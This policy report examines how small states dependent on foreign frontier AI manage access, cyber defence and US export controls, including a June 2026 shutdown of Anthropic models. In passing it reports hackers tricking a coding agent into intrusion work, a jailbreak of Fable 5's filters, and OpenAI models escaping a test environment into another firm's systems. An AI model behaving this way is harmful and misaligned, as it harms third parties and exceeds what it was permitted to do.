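# How small states that rely on foreign AI work together on safety and misuse

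## Which states are small and dependent on foreign AI, and what exactly do they depend on?

Small states use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) built by companies in other countries. The most capable general-purpose systems, which researchers call frontier models, come almost entirely from the United States and China. Singapore, Switzerland, Estonia and Rwanda use them as customers. Their governments want to keep that access, to be protected from people who use AI for fraud or hacking, and to have a say in the rules. None can secure these things alone, so they look for partners.

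A *supplier state* is one whose companies build frontier models, in practice the United States or China. A *dependent state* uses those models but builds none itself. Nearly every country is dependent by this definition, including Germany and Japan, so "small" needs a separate definition.

### Small by population, small by power

No single population figure defines a small state. The World Bank uses 1.5 million people, which covers some 40 to 50 countries. The Forum of Small States (FOSS), an informal group at the United Nations (UN) that Singapore has chaired since 1992, admits countries of up to 10 million. The limits differ largely because they serve different purposes. In *Introductory Remarks*, Shanmugam (2012), then Singapore's foreign minister, recalled that FOSS began as a way for small countries to support one another's candidates for UN posts. A larger membership can give those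 candidates more votes.

Political scientists often define small states by power rather than population. A small power may matter to its neighbours but does not shape world affairs. Economists have a similar concept, the small open economy, which trades at world prices and is too small to change them. For AI, this lack of market influence describes the problem better than population does, because a country that buys a tiny share of a company's output has to accept the company's terms, along with any conditions set by the company's home government.

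FOSS now has 108 members, more than half of the UN's 193. *Small States*, from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists chapters in New York, Geneva, Vienna and London. FOSS is a loose body that, by Shanmugam's account, charges no dues, has no decision-making authority and takes no common negotiating positions. When 55 of its members wanted to push shared positions in UN talks in 2023, they formed a separate Small States Group. A shared interest in rules holds the membership together. *Small States and the Multilateral System* (Lupel, Pitakdumrongkit and Ng, 2024) argues that countries with little military or economic weight depend on international rules for their security and development. The study grew out of roundtables run in partnership with Singapore, so it partly reflects a small state's view of itself, but its reasoning does not depend on Singapore's involvement.

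Beyond that, the members have little in common, as five examples show. The figures are rounded and are for the mid-2020s, and trade means exports plus imports of goods and services.

| State | Population | Trade as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | about 6 million | about 320% |
| Switzerland | about 9 million | about 135% |
| Estonia | about 1.4 million | about 150% |
| Rwanda | about 14 million | about 70% |
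| Cabo Verde | about 0.5 million | about 100% |

A *trade-dependent state* has imports and exports that are large relative to its economy, so it cannot easily cut itself off from foreign suppliers. Singapore is the extreme case, though much of its trade-to-GDP ratio comes from goods that pass through its port on the way elsewhere. Rwanda trades the least relative to its economy and is far poorer than Singapore, but it also imports its frontier AI. Unlike the others, Estonia has a vote in the European Union (EU), whose market is large enough for AI companies to care about its law.

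Rwanda is also over the limit, but it stays in FOSS because the forum applies the limit at entry and never removes members that outgrow it. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) notes that several members have done so since 1992.

The United Arab Emirates is harder to place, but it is best counted as a dependent state with unusual means. Its population is now a little above 10 million, and its government finances the Falcon family of models. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the country's AI investment at home and abroad since early 2024 at about $148 billion. But Falcon is not a frontier model, and the chips in Emirati data centres are American. To get them, the country accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Its deals show what a very rich buyer can negotiate, so they are not a good guide to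 what Estonia could get.

The term "middle power" usually refers to some mix of military capability, regional influence and diplomatic conduct, though scholars dispute the mix. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has enough market, regional influence or regulatory activity to affect how companies deploy their models there. Small states also host no frontier developer, but most have too little influence over deployment to meet this definition. A small country whose regulation other countries copy could still qualify.

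### Five layers of dependence

**Chips.** Frontier models train and run on specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia dominates their design. The Sovereign AI Index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers government-backed projects meant to reduce reliance on foreign AI. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* lists Nvidia as GPU supplier to 45% of the index's infrastructure projects. China is not yet a real alternative source. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that China's Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

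A supplier state can stop new chip shipments as soon as a licensing rule takes effect, but chips already installed keep working. The importing state falls behind over years, as its hardware ages and rivals buy better chips. The United States came close to rationing chip exports in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a framework that gave eighteen close allies preferential access and capped the computing power that most other countries could import. Singapore, Switzerland, Estonia and Rwanda were all in the capped group. The Trump administration rescinded the framework that May, before its main obligations began.

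**Data centres and cloud.** Few users own such chips, and most rent time on them from cloud companies. Roughly four fifths to nine tenths of AI computing power is in the United States and China, depending on the estimate. CNAS puts the two countries' share of the computing power needed to develop and deploy frontier AI at 90%. That figure goes back to May 2025, when Epoch AI found about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a longer study with the same figures, gives them as shares of its own dataset, which does not cover every machine. Epoch AI's newer estimate, from October 2026, uses customs records and finds that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, for a total of 82%. Because the methods differ, the lower total is not evidence that computing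 power is spreading out.

Ownership is even more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A data centre in Singapore can therefore belong to an American company that must obey US government orders. Stanford University's AI Index, as reported by MeriTalk, counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but the number of sites is a poorer guide to AI capacity than the chip figures.

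A cloud company can close an account within hours, while a data centre that the state owns is much harder to shut off from abroad because the machines stay where they are. But spare parts, software updates and the next generation of chips still come from the same few firms, so CNAS concludes that national data centres mostly shift a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

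Small states depend on foreign developers for the most capable trained models. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing the CNAS index of April 2026, report that all fifty of the top-ranked models came from the United States and China. CNAS's August update says "virtually all" instead, based on a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Some small states build their own models, but these can't replace the most capable foreign ones. Switzerland trained Apertus from scratch, and Singapore has SEA-LION, which handles Southeast Asian languages. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that about two thirds of the government-backed models that countries trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, the internal numbers that a model learns in training. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Cost explains most of this gap. Woodward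 and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the working unit of frontier computing in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars, at least as much as Cabo Verde's economy produces in a year.

States can lose this layer fastest. In June 2026, a US directive led the American developer Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for every customer worldwide at short notice.

Small states also depend on research that others publish, including research on how to make AI safe. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment and influence*, a summary of the 2026 AI Index, reports that China leads in the volume of AI publications and in citations, while the United States produces more of the notable models. Chinese institutions published less research on responsible AI than American ones in 2024 but more in 2025. Papers already published remain available,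 but new ones can become scarce even if no government restricts them. Digital Today, also drawing on the AI Index, reports that transparency is declining as private companies gain influence over the field. As that happens, a small state that relies on developers' publications to understand frontier models will know less about each new generation.

Small states are least dependent on other countries for skilled people. The Next Web (2026) reported that Switzerland has more AI researchers and developers per head than any other country, and that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. Countries lose skilled people slowly, because they leave one at a time, but replacing them is also slow because training takes years. Talent alone does little to reduce dependence on foreign AI, as Switzerland still rents its frontier models from abroad.

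### Renting a service or holding the weights

How exposed a state is at the model layer depends on how it gets the model. Most users reach a frontier model through a hosted service, either a chat website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The model stays on the provider's servers, which receive the user's text and send back the answer. The provider can therefore refuse requests, filter answers, log what users do, block an account, replace the model with a different version or withdraw it. This control allows the provider both to guard against harmful use and to cut off a customer.

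The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, as files that anyone may download, run and alter. No government can switch off a copy stored on a ministry's own disk, but the developer cannot monitor that copy either, and a user with modest skill can train the safeguards out of it. The developer or its government may also decide to keep later versions closed.

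A state that holds a model's weights also needs the hardware to run them. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of any single GPU, so running it requires many expensive chips. A small state that downloads an open model but runs it on a foreign cloud still depends on a foreign provider. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to keep lawfully obtained weights together with the hardware to run them. Many states already build on foreign weights. Meta's Llama is the most common base for the government-backed models in the CNAS index, and Singapore is among the countries that have built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

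### Misuse by people and failures of the AI

The harm that reaches small states through these channels has two sources. One is *misuse*, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers told Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive security tests. The agent then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work of trying to break into about thirty organisations, and a few of the intrusions succeeded.

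In a *failure of the AI itself*, the system does damage that its operators did not intend. OpenAI disclosed such a case in July 2026. Several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test environment the company believed was isolated, got out and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. Woodward and Rogoyski object to the phrase "gone rogue" because people had lowered the safeguards and had not properly isolated the environment. That is a fair point about blame, but the problem remains because no one had asked the models to enter another firm's systems. Schwab and colleagues cite similar findings from the UK's AI Security Institute, which recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by AI agents against real systems and people across ten test runs.

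A state has different tools against misuse and against failures. Against misuse it has criminal law and the police, at least when the offender or the money is within reach. Against failures it can restrict what AI systems may touch inside its own hospitals and ministries, and it doesn't need its own frontier model to do this. It has almost no control over what happens inside a laboratory in California. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, prohibitions target what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system is able to do, so authorities have to wait for harm before they can enforce them. Outside the EU, none of those jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

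Neither set of tools avoids the problem that the useful capability and the dangerous one are often the same. A model that can find an unknown flaw in code will find it both for an engineer who wants to repair it and for a thief who wants to exploit it. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent identified a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that only attackers had known about, and developers patched it before anyone exploited it. A year later British and American government testers ran Kimi K3 against a simulated company network, and it completed the whole intrusion in one of ten attempts. Anyone with the hardware can now run that model. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a dependent state may lose access to the best models for its own defence while attackers keep something nearly as good. The opposite danger is just as real, because a small state that presses suppliers for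 wide access is also asking them to widen access for people who would attack it.

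## What does access to frontier AI give a small state, and how far can substitutes replace it?

How hard a small state should press for access depends on what access is worth to it. Use is the easiest part of that to measure. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or code) in the first three months of 2026.

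| Economy | Rank | Share using generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 1 | 70.1% |
| Singapore | 2 | 63.4% |
| Norway | 3 | 48.6% |
| Ireland | 4 | 48.4% |
| New Zealand | 7 | 43.0% |
| Qatar | 10 | 41.8% |
| Switzerland | 14 | 37.8% |
| United States | 21 | 31.3% |
| World | | 17.8% |

Half of the top ten countries have fewer than 10 million people, but these are rich countries, and neither Estonia nor Rwanda is in the top 25. By the second quarter Singapore had reached 64.3% and the world 18.8%, according to Microsoft figures that the Thai news site RYT9 reported in September 2026.

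Microsoft scales up anonymised data from its own platforms to account for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. Coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The bigger limitation is that someone who asked a chatbot for a single recipe counts the same as a programmer who uses AI all day.

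Anthropic instead measures how intensively countries use AI, though only for its own model, Claude. Its usage index compares a country's use of Claude with the level expected from its working-age population, so 1 means average use. Anthropic's *Economic Index* put Singapore at 4.6 in September 2025. The blog post *Claude AI Usage by Country* (2026) cites the January 2026 edition as putting Singapore at 4.19, behind Israel at 4.90. By July, Australia led with more than six, according to *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026). Singapore ranks near the top on both companies' measures, although the order changes between editions.

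### Use and economic gain

None of these figures measures what people produced. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher income per head tends to have about 0.7% higher use of Claude. Rich countries have better internet connections and more office work, so they would use AI more even if it added nothing to their economies. Much of the use is also personal, making up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026).

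Surveys provide slightly more direct evidence. Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026) reports on a Microsoft study in which 66% of AI users in Singapore said they were producing work they could not have created a year earlier, against 58% worldwide. These figures are self-assessments, and Microsoft sells AI. Only 24% of the users in Singapore thought their leaders agreed on an AI strategy.

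The evidence that new models bring in new users is stronger. South Korea's usage rate rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which handled Korean much better than earlier models. Use in Japan also grew as models improved in Japanese. Microsoft acknowledges that Japanese government policies took effect over the same period, so better models may not explain all of that growth. Still, a country whose language older models handled badly gains more from a new release than an English-speaking country does.

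For many people in poorer states such as Rwanda, getting online is a bigger obstacle to using AI than US export rules. In the countries that Microsoft groups as the Global South, 65.7% of people have internet access, compared with 90.1% in the Global North, and 15.4% use generative AI, compared with 27.5%.

### Cyber defence and the head start

Access to the newest model matters most in computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners. The Edge Singapore reported that the company held back a wider release after finding that the model could discover security holes that had gone undetected for years. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, was among those testing it. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street's bank leaders to an urgent meeting about the risks. Britain's AI Security Institute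 (AISI) also measured the model's abilities, so at least one state that relies on foreign AI had its own evidence.

Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, MDDI (2026), told Parliament on 5 May that the government had no access to Mythos and knew of no local bank that did. "Without direct access, we cannot test the model ourselves," it said. It relied on published evaluations, threat intelligence and conversations with AI companies, and worked with partners that had access to the model. The ministry's prepared answer did not cover whether Singapore was seeking direct access or whether those partnerships had led to any repairs. Louis Chua, an opposition member, asked about both, according to The Online Citizen's *CSA orders critical infrastructure owners to review cybersecurity as AI threats escalate* (2026).

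Defenders with access to a closed frontier model can search their own systems and repair what they find before an open model of similar skill comes out, which anyone with the hardware can run without safeguards. Defenders without that access start searching on the same day as the attackers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models of early and mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

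Other researchers have argued that "trailing-edge" organisations, which are underfunded and run old systems, face better-equipped attackers and cannot adopt AI defences on their own. Woodward and Rogoyski apply this argument to whole countries. A state can end up in that position because of price, missing infrastructure or another government's export decision. Attacks are also getting cheaper. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model of eighteen months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65.

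The argument is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, the AI-run attacks seen so far mostly exploited old faults, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which can be fixed without a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves judge that money spent on basic security almost certainly buys a poor state more protection than money spent on training models. Second, when a partner with early access finds a flaw in a common browser or operating system, the manufacturer's update reaches Singapore too. However, these updates don't cover software that only Singapore uses, such as a ministry's custom-built system, and they help only organisations that install them quickly.

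MDDI also replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had comparable cyber abilities and was more widely available. AISI's test results support the claim of comparable abilities. On AISI's hardest set of tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos 68.6%, Digital Today reported. A security team that rents such a model may still get less help than the tests suggest, because commercial versions have safeguards that can block requests for a working attack, even when the team is testing its own network.

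### "A small proportion of AI demand"

After the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June, another Singaporean member of Parliament, Kenneth Tiong, asked whether the country needed frontier AI and, if not, how long a lag it could accept. MDDI (2026) answered in writing on 7 July. It said that frontier models help with specific uses such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but that "these form a small proportion of AI demand", and that capable models were already available for most work in industry, government and research. The ministry said Singapore should be realistic and make the most of what it could still get, while keeping several providers. It did not say how long a lag would be acceptable.

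The ministry names cybersecurity as one of its exceptions, so its view contradicts Woodward and Rogoyski less than it seems to. Its claim about proportion still needs testing, and Anthropic's June report has relevant worldwide data. Only 10% of conversations in the company's chat and office products ran on Opus, which it counts among its most capable models. Most everyday questions therefore go to cheaper models, as we would expect if MDDI's claim is right. In Claude Code, the company's programming tool, Opus's share was 54%. These figures are an imperfect test, because some people who chose a cheaper model for its price might have done better with Opus.

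Counting conversations also understates the value of the difficult ones. Anthropic found that work typical of the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, as work typical of the worst-paid third. A bank can run its customer service on last year's model and lose very little, but if its security team relies on the same model and misses one serious flaw, the loss could exceed everything the bank saved on routine work. MDDI is probably right about the volume of demand, but volume is a poor guide to how much a country would lose without frontier AI.

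States that lag behind the frontier also benefit as older capabilities become cheaper to reproduce. Better algorithms alone halve the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance roughly every eight months, according to research that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions in 2026. Last year's capability is enough for most office work, but it is less reassuring in security, where an opponent may have this year's.

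### Several suppliers

The cheapest substitute for a frontier model is one from another supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend having at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different countries, and keeping an open-weight model in reserve. Two American suppliers would protect a customer if one went bankrupt or raised its prices, but a single US government order could cut off access to both.

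A second contract is of little use if the software works with only one model. Roy Ka-Wei Lee proposes in a Straits Times opinion piece, *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* (2026), that public services send simple queries to a small, locally controlled model, pass only the harder ones to a frontier model and leave sensitive decisions to staff. If the frontier model becomes unavailable, a service built this way slows down or loses features but keeps running. Switching to a replacement model needs regular testing, because the replacement may misread instructions written for the original.

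A state that wants more than a second contract has to pay for its own capacity. Woodward and Rogoyski give cost ranges, which they synthesized themselves and intend only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Form of national control | What it involves | Indicative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inference (running models) | Domestic hardware that serves open-weight or licensed models to government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
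| Data and governance | Control of national data and legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and institutional |
| National models | Adapting an open-weight model to local languages and priorities | Single-digit millions of dollars per model |
| Evaluation and talent | Independent testing and people able to run and adapt models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

For comparison, they cite projections that training a single frontier model in late 2027 will cost one to three billion dollars. A small rich state could afford everything in the table. Cabo Verde could probably manage an adapted model and some legal powers, but an evaluation body costing tens of millions a year would consume around 1% of its GDP.

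### Kimi K3 as a reserve

Open-weight models protect a state from having its access shut off from abroad, and they can also be far cheaper than closed ones. AISI estimated that, at the developers' list prices, one long attack simulation cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. That price difference may matter more to a poor country than any export rule.

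The best evidence on how well such a reserve would handle security work comes from the joint British and American test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model as a service. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence that lets others run them on their own infrastructure.

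The institutes used two tests. In one, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, the model is given a known flaw and tries to build a working attack on it. The benchmark covers 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and gives credit for each stage of the attack completed. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the previous best open model, scored 24%. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never reached it, while the most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

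The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Result on The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete intrusions in ten attempts | | 1 | 6 and 7 |

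One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is the better comparison. The simulation was also easier than a real intrusion, since the institutes gave the model initial access to a network that nobody was defending. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

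In May, MDDI predicted that open models would probably match Mythos and GPT-5.5 within months. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts when AISI tested it, and about three months later Kimi K3 came close to that with a single success. By then, newer closed models were succeeding six or seven times in ten, and Kimi K3 had not produced one full browser exploit. A state that relied on Kimi K3 would have been near the spring's frontier on The Last Ones but well short of it on browser exploits.

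Both tests measure attack, so they don't show how good Kimi K3 is at finding flaws, reading logs and writing repairs, which is most of what a defender needs. In at least one encouraging case, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off OpenAI's models when they broke into its systems in July, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### What it would cost to run

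Suppose a government wants to offer Kimi K3 to 20,000 officials from its own data centres. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips). With about 140 gigabytes of memory each, 64 accelerators have about 9 terabytes in total, enough for the model's 2.8 terabytes of weights and the text users are working on. The government buys two of these clusters and puts them in different places, so the service can continue if one fails.

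Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a cluster of 100,000 chips work out to $30,000 to $50,000 and 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip. A small buyer gets no bulk discount, so the example uses the top of both ranges. The other figures are assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 128 accelerators at $50,000 each ($6.4 million), replaced after four years | $1.6 million |
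| Electricity | 1.8 kilowatts per accelerator all year, at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour | $0.4 million |
| Space, spare parts and support | 20% of the purchase price | $1.3 million |
| Staff | Ten engineers at $200,000 each | $2.0 million |
| Total | | $5.3 million |

That is about $265 per official, and roughly 0.2% of Cabo Verde's annual output. If the chips cost twice as much, the total rises to about $8.2 million. Staff are the largest expense, and they may also be the hardest to get in a country with few AI engineers.

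Whether 64 chips are enough depends on how people use them. If each chip writes 200 tokens a second under load, the cluster writes 12,800. A reader needs about 30 a second, so the cluster can answer some 400 people at once, or 2% of the officials, which is reasonable for chat. Agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use far more tokens. A single security run of 100 million tokens would occupy the whole cluster for more than two hours if the model had to write all of them. Most would be text that it reads, which takes less time, but a security team running dozens of agents would still leave too little capacity for everyone else. This is one reason a national system for ministries, hospitals and power companies falls in Woodward and Rogoyski's range of tens to hundreds of millions.

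A state that owns the machines still depends on developers to release new open models. In July 2026 the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to plan as if any particular open model might become unavailable.

### Regional models and shared machines

Singapore and Switzerland have both paid for models of their own, for different reasons. AI Singapore, a national research programme, trained the first versions of SEA-LION from scratch, but recent versions adapt open models from companies such as Google and Alibaba. Lee values SEA-LION for two roles that do not require it to outperform frontier models: as a fallback that could keep routine services running while Singapore looks for a replacement, and as a way to serve languages and social norms that global companies neglect.

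Apertus is more independent. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained it with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. They published the training data and code along with the weights, so outsiders can check how they made it. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3, and runs on a single server. It is a cheap backup for summarising documents or answering questions about public services, but it is too small to replace Mythos.

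The language argument for regional models is getting weaker for some languages. On one standard knowledge test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 20 percentage points lower in Japanese than in English in 2023. On a harder test in 2025, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English. But Japanese has more than 100 million speakers, and smaller languages may not have seen the same gains. The multilingual test that Microsoft uses to track progress covers fourteen languages, including Swahili and Indonesian but not Estonian or Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language. Small states therefore have good reason to build tests in their own languages, even if they never train a model.

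Sharing machines lowers the price further. Three states that split the two clusters above would pay less than $2 million a year each, provided their officials did not all need them at once. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each, which Estonia could never build alone. Even Britain's national AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws only about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws some 25 to 35 times as much. A shared European machine would still run on imported chips. The states sharing it would also need to agree in advance whose work gets priority during a cyberattack that hits all of them, because a state whose reserve sits in a neighbour's data centre depends on that neighbour to keep it running.

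## What happens when the supplier's government restricts access?

The United States has restricted other countries' access to AI in two very different ways. In January 2025 it published a rule that would have rationed chips. The rule listed favoured countries and gave four months' notice. On a Friday afternoon in June 2026 it sent a private letter to one company, and that evening two models went offline worldwide.

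### The Framework for AI Diffusion

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. The bureau (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, accepted that foreign buyers would find good uses for advanced AI, but held that every export, even to a close ally, made it more likely that chips or models would end up in China or another embargoed country. Officials had to judge each application by the destination, the amount of computing power and the security measures the buyer agreed to.

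The rule put the eighteen favoured allies in a top tier and most other countries in a capped middle tier. Arms-embargoed countries such as China were in the bottom tier and could import almost no chips. The list of allies, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), includes five with fewer than 10 million people: Denmark, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand and Norway. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Singapore, Switzerland and Rwanda were in the middle tier. NATO membership does not explain the choice, since Estonia is a member and Ireland is not. The supplement also offered a larger allocation to capped countries whose governments gave Washington assurances, but it listed no countries in that category.

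CH++'s *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland’s AI Potential* gives the Swiss cap for 2025 to 2027 as 790 million units of Total Processing Performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. This is equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which is far more than a government needs to serve its own officials but only half of one frontier training cluster.

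Governments in the middle tier objected quickly, partly because they did not understand why they had been placed in it. Swissinfo quoted Guy Parmelin, the Swiss economics minister, asking whether the reason was security or a wish to slow down development in Switzerland. It also reported that Switzerland had hired Akin Gump, one of Washington's largest lobbying firms. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" in a joint statement on the website of Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

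CEPA's *Trump Should Support European AI Allies* counts 17 of the EU's 27 members in the middle tier of the US export controls on AI chips. The objection to this division was reasonable, because a company deciding whether to build a data centre in Finland or Estonia would have had a reason to choose Finland that had nothing to do with either country's own policies. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's European association, made a similar objection in its *response to US consultation on Export Control on advanced AI chips* (2025).

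The framework also contained the first US export control on model weights. It covered closed models trained with 10^26 or more arithmetic operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach that total in about twelve days, so only the largest models met the threshold. Open-weight models were exempt. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, another exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export closed weights to anywhere except embargoed states. The rule applied to copies of a model and did not restrict the use of hosted services.

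On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the obligations began, BIS announced that it would rescind the framework and told its staff not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). The Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies (quoted in Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*). The middle-tier states got the result they wanted, but there is little sign that their objections produced it, and the department's stated reason does not address the Swiss or Baltic complaints.

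### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that block most hacking-related requests. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its filters. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

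The US government learned of the report. According to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused (cited in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain the danger.

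Anthropic had about ninety minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and no reliable way to check its users' nationality. It switched off both models for everyone, Americans included. Its other models stayed available, as it told customers that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

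Lutnick sent a second letter two weeks later, on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the ban on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* put the list at around 100 organisations. All of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

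| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public, worldwide | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | About 100 US organisations |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide, with a stricter filter | US organisations first, with foreign partners to follow |

Anthropic accepted conditions in return. According to Spencer Fane's summary of Lutnick's letter of 30 June, the company committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and offered staff and computing power for joint research.

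Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The filter also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests, which the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Foreign customers therefore got back a slightly worse product, on terms that the US government and an American company had settled between them. The Commerce Department can reimpose the licence requirement if "circumstances change", and the letter gives customers no right to notice or appeal.

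### Who kept access

About 200 organisations already had Mythos Preview, the April version, and some of them kept it throughout. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names two of them, the American companies Cisco and Dragos, an industrial security firm. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. According to Chatham House, the EU had negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it Mythos in early June, and the order came days later. Nextgov reported that the order also affected a US government user, the National Security Agency, which was using the newest version of Mythos.

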